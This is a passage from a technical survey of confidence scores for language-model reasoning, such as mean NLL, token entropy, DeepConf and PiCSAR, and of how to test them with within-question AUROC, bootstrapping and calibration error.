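| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.708 | 0.741 | 0.649 |

All the scores remain well above 0.5, so they are not just measures of length. But the gap between summed and mean entropy shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.07. Length may explain part of this remaining gap, since solutions in the same quartile can differ considerably in length, especially in the quartile with the longest solutions. On GSM8K, the gap within quartiles is at most 0.034, and mean entropy is slightly ahead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

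For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure for mean token entropy rises from 0.390 over all pairs to 0.649 within quartiles. Pairs from different quartiles must therefore have lowered the overall figure, which means that longer solutions tended to have lower mean entropy despite being wrong more often. Some may have been repetitive, since decoding hit the 2,048-token limit for 82 of the 500 problems and a model stuck in a loop has very low entropy.

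The researchers also used the scores to decide which problems should get more computation. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 with 8 particles, then reran the problems with the least confident scores using 64. This matched the accuracy of using 64 particles on every problem with 34.2% fewer particles when they used summed entropy, 32.5% fewer with summed log-probability and 7.5% fewer with mean token entropy, averaged over three runs. These savings depend on exactly where each accuracy curve reaches the target. Averaged over all possible proportions of problems rerun, accuracy was 76.2% or 76.3% with each of the three scores, against 75.9% with random selection.

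### Averaging the least likely tokens

A few uncertain steps barely affect the mean over a whole trace, so in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) average the probabilities of only the least likely 10% of tokens. Of the cutoffs they tried, from 5% to 40%, those between 5% and 15% best separated correct from incorrect traces. Unlikely tokens don't always indicate a problem, though. The most frequent ones included "confuse" and "messed", but also "Okay" and "Alright", which other words could have replaced equally well.

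They used this score to select the most confident 10% of traces from each of nine models, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning. Selecting traces by mean log-probability instead produced nearly the same ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.983), with only two neighbors, Phi-4 and Qwen3-4B, swapping places. This correlation does not show whether the two scores agree on individual traces.

Repetition can badly inflate this score. Phi-4-Reasoning solved one grade-school problem in a few lines and then repeated phrases such as "We'll produce answer" for about 8,000 characters, and that trace was in the 95th percentile for confidence. The model's reasoning received an average grade of 81.5 out of 100 in the most confident half of its traces, but only 69.7 in the most confident tenth.

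Incorrect traces had higher average confidence than correct ones for four of the nine models on GSM8K and three on MATH500. These averages pool different problems, so they do not show how the score would perform within each problem.

### DeepConf and the weakest stretch

A long trace can also go wrong in one stretch while remaining fluent elsewhere. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf to detect such stretches. DeepConf computes top-k token confidence at each position, where higher values mean more confidence, and averages it over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. If confidence drops by 3 for 2,048 consecutive tokens of a 20,480-token trace, the mean over the whole trace falls by 0.3, but the lowest window mean falls by 3.

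A trace's score can be its lowest window score, the average of its lowest 10% of window scores, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf then keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of the traces and weights their votes by confidence. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them. They tested five models on four competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT and BRUMO) and three of those models on graduate-level science questions, for 23 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly when DeepConf kept the top 10%.

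| Score used to select traces | Average of 23 combinations | DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 83.0 | 69.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 |
| Mean over the whole trace | 83.9 | 84.3 | 74.0 | 80.3 |
| Lowest window | 84.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| Lowest 10% of windows | 84.0 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 90.5 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5 | 83.9 | 75.7 | 88.9 |
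| First 10% of tokens | 81.9 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 90.6 |

Selection raised average accuracy by about one point, and the choice between the whole-trace mean and the lowest window changed it by only half a point. Results for individual models and benchmarks varied much more. Selecting by any score except the one from the first 10% of tokens raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT by at least nine points, while Qwen3-8B lost accuracy on AIME 2025 with every score. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models being confident in wrong answers. The low accuracy with the first 10% of tokens fits their explanation that models begin a trace by restating the problem and planning.

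The best-known result is 99.9% accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, against 97.0% for majority voting. The exam has 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem. Fu and colleagues repeated each experiment 64 times, but always with the same problems and pool of traces, so the repetitions do not measure how the method would do on a different exam.

DeepConf can also stop a trace early, as soon as a window's confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete traces. With a budget of 512 traces, the stricter form of this method used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting on the competition problems, usually with similar or better accuracy. Much of the saving comes from a separate rule that stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, majority voting used 200 million tokens. Stopping traces with low confidence reduced this to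 140 million, and adding the voting rule reduced it to 66 million.

### Why the lowest window falls with length

The lowest of several numbers tends to be lower when there are more of them. Suppose the averages of separate windows vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the lowest of two windows will be 0.28 below the mean, and the lowest of ten will be 0.77 below. A longer trace would therefore get a lower confidence score even if the model were equally confident throughout.

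If confidence varied independently from token to token, this effect would be small. Averaging 2,048 tokens would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of √2,048, or about 45, so all the windows would have nearly the same average. But if confidence drifts slowly, neighboring tokens have similar confidence, and averaging removes much less of the variation.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, measured this drift in 8,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with 16 traces for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Extending the opening part of a long trace from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens reduced its lowest window score by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. When the tokens of each trace were shuffled, which removes the drift but keeps the values, the fall was only 0.15. An artificial signal with the same mix of slow and fast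 fluctuations but random timing fell by 1.10 and 0.75, so drift alone can account for the whole effect.

Mallappa then tested how well each score separated correct from incorrect traces for the same problem. Only problems with both kinds of trace can contribute to this test, which left 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K. Traces that hit the token limit without an answer did not count.

| Within-question AUROC | MATH500 | GSM8K |
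|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Trace length beat the window score on MATH500 and roughly tied with it on GSM8K. After a regression removed the part of the window score that length could predict, the rest was no better than guessing. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces were shorter than one window, so their lowest-window score was their mean confidence.

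Low confidence and errors may still be related despite this test result. Mallappa found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens. Incorrect traces had more of these words per thousand tokens. If hesitation both lowers confidence and lengthens a trace, removing the effect of length also removes some of the evidence of hesitation. The result is also uncertain for MATH500, where the 95% interval for the last row runs from 0.372 to 0.607.

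A shorter window might be a better detector. On MATH500, an average that gave most weight to roughly the last 256 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.585 to 0.684, which is still below the AUROC for solution length. On GSM8K, no alternative tested with the same approach beat the 2,048-token window.

An evaluator can also train a small model to score the whole trajectory of confidence instead of using a fixed rule. Mallappa measured how strongly confidence fluctuated in eight frequency bands, from drifts over 256 tokens to changes every two tokens, and used logistic regression to weight the bands. The resulting AUROC was 0.566 on MATH500 and 0.644 on GSM8K. With length removed, it was 0.601 on GSM8K but only 0.509 on MATH500, where the model had about 25 problems to train on in each round of testing. Confidence fluctuated slightly faster from token to token in incorrect traces, but combining a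 score based on this with length did not improve on length alone.

None of the scores consistently improved the final vote. Mallappa also simulated early stopping, but sampling fewer traces worked better on MATH500. With half the full compute, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy, against 88.4% for the best stopping rule. On GSM8K the methods were nearly tied. Mallappa's model was much smaller than most of those Fu and colleagues used, and the problems were easier, so DeepConf may do better where traces are longer. But Fu and colleagues mainly compared DeepConf with majority voting, so it is unclear how much of its gain comes from favoring shorter traces.

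### Trusting an answer and choosing one

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found useful information in confidence after accounting for length, while Mallappa found none in the lowest window. Both results can be true because the first compared different questions and the second compared solutions to the same question. Entropy can distinguish an easy problem from a hard one even when their solutions are equally long, and still not help choose among five solutions to the hard one.

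Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used sums over solutions of at most 2,048 tokens, while Mallappa used windows over traces of up to 8,192 tokens. Neither paper reports a within-question AUROC for summed or mean NLL. Their results support using a sum to decide which problems need another look, but do not show that it can pick the best solution to a given problem.

### Adding the probability of the answer

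Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, did use sums and means to choose among solutions to the same problem. Their method adds a score for the reasoning to a score for the answer:

$$\ln p(r \mid x) + \ln p(a \mid r, x, \text{instruction}).$$

Here $r$ is the complete solution, $a$ is its final answer, and the instruction is a prompt for the model to state that answer. The solution already contains the answer, so the second term scores the answer again in a standard format. A variant called PiCSAR-N divides only the first term by the number of tokens in the solution.

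This division changes which term determines the ranking. Suppose two solutions have reasoning scores of −100 and −110 over 500 and 550 tokens, and their answers have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The answer terms are −2.3 and −0.1. The totals are −102.3 and −110.1, so the first solution ranks higher because of its reasoning term. After division, both reasoning terms are −0.2, and the answer term puts the second solution ahead.

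The table gives accuracy on MATH500, in percent, when each rule chose from six solutions per problem.

| Model | Majority vote | Summed log-probability | Mean log-probability | Answer only | PiCSAR | PiCSAR-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.6 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
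| Qwen3-32B | 75.9 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 76.4 |

The sum beat the mean for three of the four models, by 1.0 to 2.4 points. Adding the answer term to the sum helped by less than 0.7 points in every case, so most of PiCSAR's advantage over majority voting comes from the summed log-probability. The answer term's small effect may explain why accuracy hardly changed when Leang and colleagues had a smaller model compute it.

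Choosing by the mean can become less accurate when more solutions are generated. With 32 solutions instead of 6, the accuracy of choosing by mean log-probability fell from 50.7% to 47.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.9% to 69.3% for Qwen3-8B. As with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, a larger sample makes it more likely that a wrong solution gets the best score. Choosing by the sum also became less accurate for these two models, but the drops were smaller.

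The table leaves out Llama-3.1-70B because its length-normalized results appear to contain copying errors. On two other benchmarks, its PiCSAR-N figures are identical to Qwen3-8B's, including the standard errors, and its mean log-probability figures match Qwen3-32B's PiCSAR-N figures. The paper's headline gain of 10.18 points on MATH500 comes from the Llama-3.1-70B row for PiCSAR-N, so it is not reliable.

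Gains were larger for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With PiCSAR, the model answered 61.1% of AIME 2024 problems and 51.1% of AIME 2025 problems correctly, compared with 47.8% and 38.3% with majority voting. Majority voting was a weak baseline here, since it did slightly worse than the average single solution. With only six samples, several answers often tie, and Leang and colleagues broke ties at random.

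PiCSAR also favors short solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the solutions it ranked highest averaged 16 sentences and were 53% correct, while those it ranked lowest averaged 65 sentences and were 44% correct. Leang and colleagues did not test the simpler rule of choosing the shortest of the six solutions.

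## Testing whether a score separates correct from incorrect solutions

Better accuracy from best-of-N selection is only indirect evidence that a confidence score separates correct from incorrect solutions, because accuracy also depends on how many solutions the model writes and how often it is right. A direct test compares each solution's score with its grade. It should measure separately whether the score distinguishes correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem and whether it distinguishes problems the model usually solves from the rest.

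### Sampling, grading and unfinished answers

To test whether a score ranks correct traces above incorrect ones for the same problem, an evaluator needs problems with both kinds of trace, and enough samples per problem to catch the rarer kind. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, five traces will include at least one failure 41% of the time, and 20 traces will do so 88% of the time. Zhou and colleagues sampled 512 traces per problem for each model, and in a third of their model-problem pairs the traces were still all correct or all incorrect.

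After grading, the evaluator must decide what to do with traces that never reach an answer, often because the model got stuck in a loop or hit the token limit. This choice can change the AUROC substantially. In an earlier example, three correct traces had mean NLLs of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, two incorrect ones had 0.35 and 0.50, and the AUROC was 0.83. Suppose a sixth trace repeats one sentence until it hits the limit, with a mean NLL of 0.05. If it counts as incorrect, it adds three pairs, all in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls to 5/9, or 0.56.

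Whether to include unfinished traces in the test depends on what the score is for. A program that picks among finished answers can drop traces without one, so the test should drop them too. A training method that rewards low mean NLL would also reward looping, so its test should include unfinished traces. Reporting both results, with the share of unfinished traces, covers both uses. Zhou and colleagues excluded traces without an extractable answer, about 3% of the total.

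All the scores should be computed from the same traces and averaged over the same tokens. Otherwise, a difference between mean NLL and entropy could be due to the different traces or tokens.

### Comparing within and across questions

For the within-question comparison, the evaluator computes an AUROC for each problem that has both correct and incorrect traces, then averages over problems. This gives each problem equal weight, so evenly split problems don't dominate the result by having more correct-incorrect pairs. A problem with ten correct and ten incorrect traces has 100 such pairs, whereas one with 19 correct traces and one incorrect trace has 19.

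The across-question comparison uses each problem's average confidence and its accuracy, the share of its traces that are correct. Zhou and colleagues take all pairs of problems with different accuracies and count how often the one with higher accuracy also has higher average confidence. If there are $N$ such pairs, of which $N_{\text{right}}$ are in the right order and $N_{\text{tie}}$ have equal average confidence, then

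$$\text{C-index} = \frac{N_{\text{right}} + \tfrac{1}{2} N_{\text{tie}}}{N}.$$

As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Both comparisons need a length baseline, which ranks the traces by token count alone. DeepConf's lowest-window score, for example, did no better than solution length in Mallappa's tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) included this baseline in its tests of 46 uncertainty scores on tasks outside mathematics.

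The last step is to estimate how much the result would change with different problems. A year of AIME has 30 problems, and with 512 traces each it yields 15,360 traces, but these are still evidence about only 30 problems. The evaluator should therefore bootstrap by question:

1. Draw 30 problems at random from the 30, with replacement, and keep all the traces for each one drawn.
2. Compute the AUROC of both scores on this resample and subtract one from the other.
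3. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Using the same resamples for both scores matters because a resample full of hard problems may lower both AUROCs without changing the difference between them. Agnimo and colleagues use paired resamples this way to compute their intervals for differences. When a resample contains the same problem twice, Zhou and colleagues treat traces from both copies as belonging to one question.

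### Why pooling misleads

Pooling all the traces and computing one AUROC is simpler, but the result can be badly misleading. In the two-question example from Zhou and colleagues, each question has ten traces. The first question has nine correct traces, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. The second has one correct trace, and all ten get a score of 0. Pooling gives ten correct and ten incorrect traces, or 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace.

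| Correct trace from | Incorrect trace from | Pairs | Credit toward AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | First question | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| First question | Second question | 81 | 81 |
| Second question | First question | 1 | 0 |
| Second question | Second question | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within each question, the AUROC is 0.5 because every trace has the same score. The score therefore can't help a user choose among ten solutions to either question.

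A pooled AUROC mostly compares correct and incorrect traces from different problems. If 30 problems each have ten correct and ten incorrect traces, there are 90,000 correct-incorrect pairs, and only 3,000 of them, or one in 30, come from the same problem. With 500 such problems, the share falls to one in 500.

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, an average of 99.05% of the pairs of correct and incorrect solutions came from different questions. Entropy ordered 70.9% of those pairs correctly, but only 50.9% of the pairs from the same question. It was therefore barely better than guessing for choosing among solutions to the same question, though its pooled AUROC of 0.707 might persuade someone to use it for that purpose.

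### Five models and four scores

Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, two Gemma 4 models from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They used problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They sampled from the models at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95.

The study compares four scores, each averaged over the whole trace:

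- The logit gap is the difference between the logits of the likeliest token and the 20th likeliest.
- Top-k token confidence uses the 20 likeliest tokens. The paper calls it self-certainty.
- Negative entropy is token entropy with its sign reversed. The sum covers only the 20 likeliest tokens, without rescaling.
- Maximum log-probability is the logarithm of the likeliest token's probability.

The table gives the within-question AUROC followed by the across-question C-index, averaged over the three benchmarks. It leaves out top-k token confidence, whose results were always within 0.012 of the logit gap's.

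| Model | Logit gap | Negative entropy | Maximum log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 / 0.764 | 0.499 / 0.647 | 0.493 / 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 / 0.758 | 0.502 / 0.643 | 0.501 / 0.642 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 / 0.776 | 0.666 / 0.774 | 0.667 / 0.775 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 / 0.732 | 0.482 / 0.623 | 0.471 / 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 / 0.668 | 0.510 / 0.632 | 0.508 / 0.628 |
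| Average | 0.615 / 0.740 | 0.532 / 0.664 | 0.528 / 0.659 |

Every score separated correct from incorrect solutions better across questions than within them. Within questions, entropy and maximum log-probability were about as good as guessing for four of the five models. Gemma 4-E4B was the exception, with almost the same within-question AUROC for every score.

The logit gap may do better for the Qwen models because it still varies when the model is nearly certain. With two possible tokens, raising the likelier one's probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles the logit gap, from 4.6 to 9.2, but lowers entropy by only 0.055 nats. Choosing among four equally good connectives adds 1.386 nats of entropy, so a few choices of wording can outweigh many small differences in near-certainty. Measuring the gap to the third likeliest token works nearly as well as measuring it to the 20th. In a separate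 set of traces, the average within-question AUROC was 0.614 for the third and 0.625 for the 20th.

None of the four scores is mean NLL. Maximum log-probability uses the most likely token at each position, so, like entropy, it doesn't depend on which token the model draws. For the toy distribution, it is −0.511 even if the model draws C, whose log-probability is −2.303. Mean NLL would probably rank these traces in much the same way, since the gap between the two kinds of score varies little from one long trace to another. But the study didn't test this, and a score based on the drawn tokens could contain information about decisive tokens that these four miss.

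The across-question comparison also has two advantages that have little to do with the quality of the score. It averages up to 512 traces per problem, which removes most of the noise, and it includes very easy and very hard problems, which are simpler to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated it using only problems with both correct and incorrect traces. The C-index for entropy fell from 0.664 to 0.608, still clearly above its within-question AUROC of 0.532. For the logit gap, it fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and the remaining lead over its within-question AUROC of 0.615 could be due to chance. On these problems, all four scores did worse across questions than within them for Gemma 4-26B, though this difference could also be due to chance.

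### Token types and positions

Some of the variation in these scores comes from the mix of tokens in a trace. Zhou and colleagues sorted 6.6 billion tokens by the characters they contained. Tokens made of ordinary letters were 42% of the total and had an average entropy of 0.535. Tokens containing digits were 15% and averaged 0.047. The averages for punctuation and mathematical symbols fell in between. If a tenth of a solution's tokens were digits instead of words, its mean entropy should be about 0.05 lower, whether or not the arithmetic is right.

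Correcting for this mix helped only a little. Giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight raised the within-question AUROC of the logit gap for four of the five models, by at most 0.023, and lowered it for Gemma 4-E4B. Leaving out tokens with digits raised the average AUROC of each of the four scores by less than 0.01.

Position in the trace mattered more. The logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens ranked problems almost as well as it did over whole traces, with a C-index of 0.723 compared with 0.740. Within questions, the same tokens had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. This may be because a model's early tokens mostly reflect how familiar the problem is, before its attempts have diverged.

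The last 1,000 tokens were better for telling apart solutions to the same problem, especially with the two scores that had done worst.

| Within-question AUROC | Whole trace | Last 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.626 |
| Top-k token confidence | 0.615 | 0.626 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.589 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.585 |

Entropy separated correct from incorrect solutions better when measured over the ending than over the whole trace in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. When Zhou and colleagues removed the final answer's tokens from the ending, the AUROC of the logit gap hardly changed (0.626 to 0.628), so the answer does not explain the ending's advantage, at least for that measure. An evaluator who tests entropy only as a whole-trace mean may therefore underestimate how well it separates solutions. Even so, an AUROC of 0.589 means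 that about four in ten pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution are ranked in the wrong order.

### Using early and late scores in a vote

Zhou and colleagues built a voting method on these results. The method keeps sampling solutions until 32 of them have a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256 in total. It therefore makes more attempts at problems that look hard. It then ranks the solutions by their logit gap over the last 500 tokens and weights each vote by rank, so the most confident of 40 solutions gets 40 votes and the least confident gets one.

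| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens used (256 solutions = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 256 solutions | 78.71 | 100 |
| Majority vote, 32 solutions | 78.27 | 12.5 |
| Early stopping rule, majority vote | 78.44 | 17.6 |
| Early stopping rule, late-weighted vote | 79.54 | 17.6 |
| 256 solutions, late-weighted vote | 79.71 | 100 |

The full method was 0.83 points more accurate than a majority vote over 256 solutions and used 17.6% of the tokens. But most of the saving doesn't require a confidence score, because a majority vote over 32 solutions uses even fewer tokens and loses only 0.44 points. Nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from the late weights. The baselines do not include a late-weighted vote over a fixed 32 solutions, so it is unclear how much the early rule adds.

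Adding the late weights to the early rule improved results by one to three points for the two Qwen models and Gemma 4-E4B and by half a point for GPT-OSS-20B, but made almost no difference for Gemma 4-26B. Zhou and colleagues set the early threshold on a separate competition, but they chose the logit gap and the scoring regions after studying the same three benchmarks, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new problems.

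Choosing the most confident of 256 solutions, as measured by self-certainty, gave 73.85% accuracy, almost five points below majority voting.

### Perplexity and entropy on the same samples

Kang and colleagues directly compared scores based on sampled tokens with scores based on whole distributions. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 responses to each problem in LiveBench-Math, which came out after the model and so was unlikely to be in its training data. For sample sizes from 4 to 64, they selected the best response by perplexity, by entropy, by self-certainty and by each of two related scores. This is a within-question test because the responses being compared all answer the same problem, but it measures only the accuracy of the top choice.

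Perplexity was competitive with small samples. From 16 responses onward, the scores based on whole distributions generally did better, but only self-certainty kept improving at 32 and 64. The others, including entropy, leveled off or declined.

This experiment excluded responses without an extractable answer, which tend to rank well by perplexity. Kang and colleagues attribute many of these responses to repetition, stopping early, or reasoning so long that the model stopped following the required format. These responses had low self-certainty scores.

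On LiveBench-Math, longer responses also tended to look more confident by every score, including entropy, except self-certainty. This is a problem if the model writes more when it is struggling, as Llama-3.1-8B did on MATH500. But the plots of confidence against length combine responses to different problems, so they don't show whether the longer of two solutions to the same problem looks more confident.

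Even self-certainty was less accurate than counting answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got right with 8 or 64 responses.

| Rule | MATH, 8 | MATH, 64 | GSM8K, 8 | GSM8K, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response with an answer | 49.08 | 49.09 | 82.08 | 82.08 |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.63 | 56.70 | 87.32 | 88.90 |
| Majority vote | 58.60 | 63.40 | 89.42 | 90.99 |
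| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.86 | 64.10 | 89.51 | 90.95 |

Selecting by self-certainty beat taking the first answer by five to eight points, so the score contains information about correctness. But majority voting gained more from additional samples, and its lead over self-certainty selection on MATH grew from 4.0 points to 6.7. Weighting the votes by self-certainty rank added at most 0.7 points, even though the most confident of 64 responses got 147 times as many votes as the least confident.

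One method averages the self-certainty of all responses that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest average. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 46.92% with 8 responses to 32.94% with 64. An answer that appears only once can win because of one overconfident response, while the average for a common answer stays near the middle.

### What the AUROC of 0.746 compares

*REWIND* reports a more favorable result for mean token entropy, an AUROC of 0.746 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.760). Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 20 responses to each MATH500 problem, and the AUROC pools all 9,951 non-empty responses, so it mainly compares responses to different problems. The interval comes from a bootstrap by question, which correctly measures how much the AUROC varies with the choice of problems. However, neither the AUROC nor its interval shows how well entropy separates correct from incorrect responses to the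 same problem.

*REWIND* also compares correct and incorrect responses to the same problem. For each of the 463 problems that had both, it averages entropy over all tokens in the correct responses and over all tokens in the incorrect ones. The incorrect responses had the higher average on 88% of these problems, and the median increase was 84%.

The 88% compares average entropies, whereas an AUROC compares individual responses. Averaging over several responses removes noise, so the averages can be in the right order much more often than individual responses. Suppose every problem has ten correct and ten incorrect responses, and entropy is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. A within-question AUROC of only about 0.65 would then put the averages in the right order 88% of the time. With 18 responses of one kind and two of the other, the AUROC would have to be about 0.73.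 Either value would be much better than guessing, and better than the average of 0.532 that Zhou and colleagues found for entropy.

The two studies used very different models and problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave both correct and incorrect responses on 93% of the MATH500 problems, so it often failed on problems it could solve. Incorrect responses had higher entropy on problems the model usually solved than on those it usually failed. Entropy may rise when the model makes an accidental error but not when it repeats the same misconception in every attempt. The researchers also reviewed the results by hand and found confident errors without a clear spike in entropy on 7.6% of all problems.

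*REWIND* tests mean NLL itself as a baseline for its repair method. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and kept the one with the highest mean log-probability, and therefore the lowest mean NLL.

| MATH500 accuracy (%) | One response, temperature 1 | One response, temperature 0.25 | Lowest mean NLL of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.1 | 66.8 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B | 44.2 | 44.8 | 50.2 |
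| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4 | 57.0 | 61.4 |

Choosing by mean NLL beat the better single response by four to six points for all three models, so mean NLL can help select among solutions to the same problem. The comparison omits majority voting and a length baseline, so choosing the most common answer might have done as well or better.

### Ranking is not calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration asks whether stated confidence equals accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 0.8 confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

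$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total.

A score can do well on AUROC and badly on expected calibration error (ECE), or the reverse. If half the answers are correct, a score of 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.98 for every incorrect one has an AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.485 with ten equal-width bins. For the same answers, a constant score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

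*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) reports the AUROC and calibration error of perplexity and mean token entropy for Qwen3-1.7B when it answered without showing its reasoning. On trivia questions, perplexity had a slightly higher AUROC than entropy (0.710 against 0.694) but a much larger calibration error (0.739 against 0.567). On GSM8K, perplexity's calibration error was 0.924, which means that it gave confidence near 1 while the model's accuracy was near zero. Both measures had AUROCs below 0.4 on GSM8K, but these estimates are imprecise because the model gave so few correct answers.

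### Why exp(−mean NLL) is not the chance of being right

Exponentiating the negative of mean NLL gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This number lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a mean NLL of 0.2 gives 0.82, which describes how predictable a typical token was. Adding a page of predictable text to a solution raises the number without making the answer more likely to be right.

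The formula exp(−mean NLL) also doesn't give the probability that the model reaches the answer. In the earlier example of a model that answers 180 or 204, the trace ending in 180 has a mean NLL of 0.458, so the formula gives 0.63, but the model reaches 180 only 40% of the time. For a trace ending in 204, the formula gives 0.45, but the model reaches that answer 60% of the time. Even the probability of reaching an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

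Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, examined calibration at each step of a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems, and Zhao computed the mean log-probability of the tokens in each step. Exponentiating this mean gave first-step confidences from 0.906 to 1.000, but the model solved only 63% of the problems.

For the main result, Zhao converted the mean log-probability $\bar\ell$ of a step to a confidence with a shifted sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-(\bar\ell + 1.5)})$. The calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This rise may come from the formula rather than from token probabilities becoming less trustworthy as the reasoning goes on. A mean log-probability cannot exceed zero, so this confidence cannot exceed 0.818. At the first step it ranged only from 0.802 to 0.818, so all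 the solutions fall into one bin and the calibration error is the average confidence minus the accuracy, or about 0.816 − 0.630.

Zhao reports that average confidence stayed nearly constant in later steps, so the rise in calibration error must come from lower accuracy. Every step is graded by whether the final answer was correct, and only longer solutions have an eighth step. The calibration error of 0.312 at that step implies that about half of those solutions were correct. Harder problems probably needed more steps, so the trend may show only that the model did worse on harder problems. The sample at the eighth step is also small, with 42 solutions in one of Zhao's tables and 25 in another.

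The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of step. Without the shift of 1.5, the sigmoid can never exceed 0.5, however confident the model is. The unshifted sigmoid still had a lower calibration error at the first step, 0.133, because 0.5 happened to be closer to the model's 63% accuracy than the shifted sigmoid's 0.816 was. Both formulas rank the solutions in the same order. The sample matters too, since the same model got about 90% right in Zhao's larger run on all 1,319 test problems. At that accuracy, a confidence of 0.816 would have been too low.

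Zhao found answer entropy more useful. After each step, the model completed the solution five times, and Zhao measured how much the final answers varied. On MATH500, 64% of solutions were correct when this entropy never rose from one step to the next, compared with 30% when it did. On the full GSM8K test set, the figures were 93% and 82%. Each problem had only one main solution, so these figures compare solutions to different problems. In the 300-problem sample, the difference persisted after Zhao controlled for solution length, question length and how often three separate solutions agreed, so it probably isn't just due to easy problems.

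An evaluator can use graded traces from other problems to fit a curve that maps mean NLL or entropy to the probability that a solution is correct. The AUROC does not change as long as the curve keeps the traces in the same order. The fit may fail if the model, temperature or difficulty of the problems changes.

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities may not help in choosing a solution. In the two-question example from Zhou and colleagues, suppose every trace for the first question gets a confidence of 0.9 and every trace for the second gets 0.1. These values equal the questions' accuracies, so the calibration error is zero, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

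## Comparing scores across models and stages of training

Mean NLL and mean token entropy depend on how a model splits text into tokens, how predictable its writing style is, and how it was trained. A model that scores lower than another on either measure is therefore not necessarily right more often.

Mean NLL depends on how many tokens a model's tokenizer splits the text into. Suppose two models give the same solution the same total probability, with a summed surprisal of 100 nats. If one splits the text into 500 tokens and the other into 625, their mean NLLs are 0.20 and 0.16. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference.

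Average scores can be misleading even when models split text into tokens in nearly the same way. Yang and colleagues gave science and mathematics exam questions to five models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1. The branching factor in the table is the exponential of entropy per token.

| Model | Branching factor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
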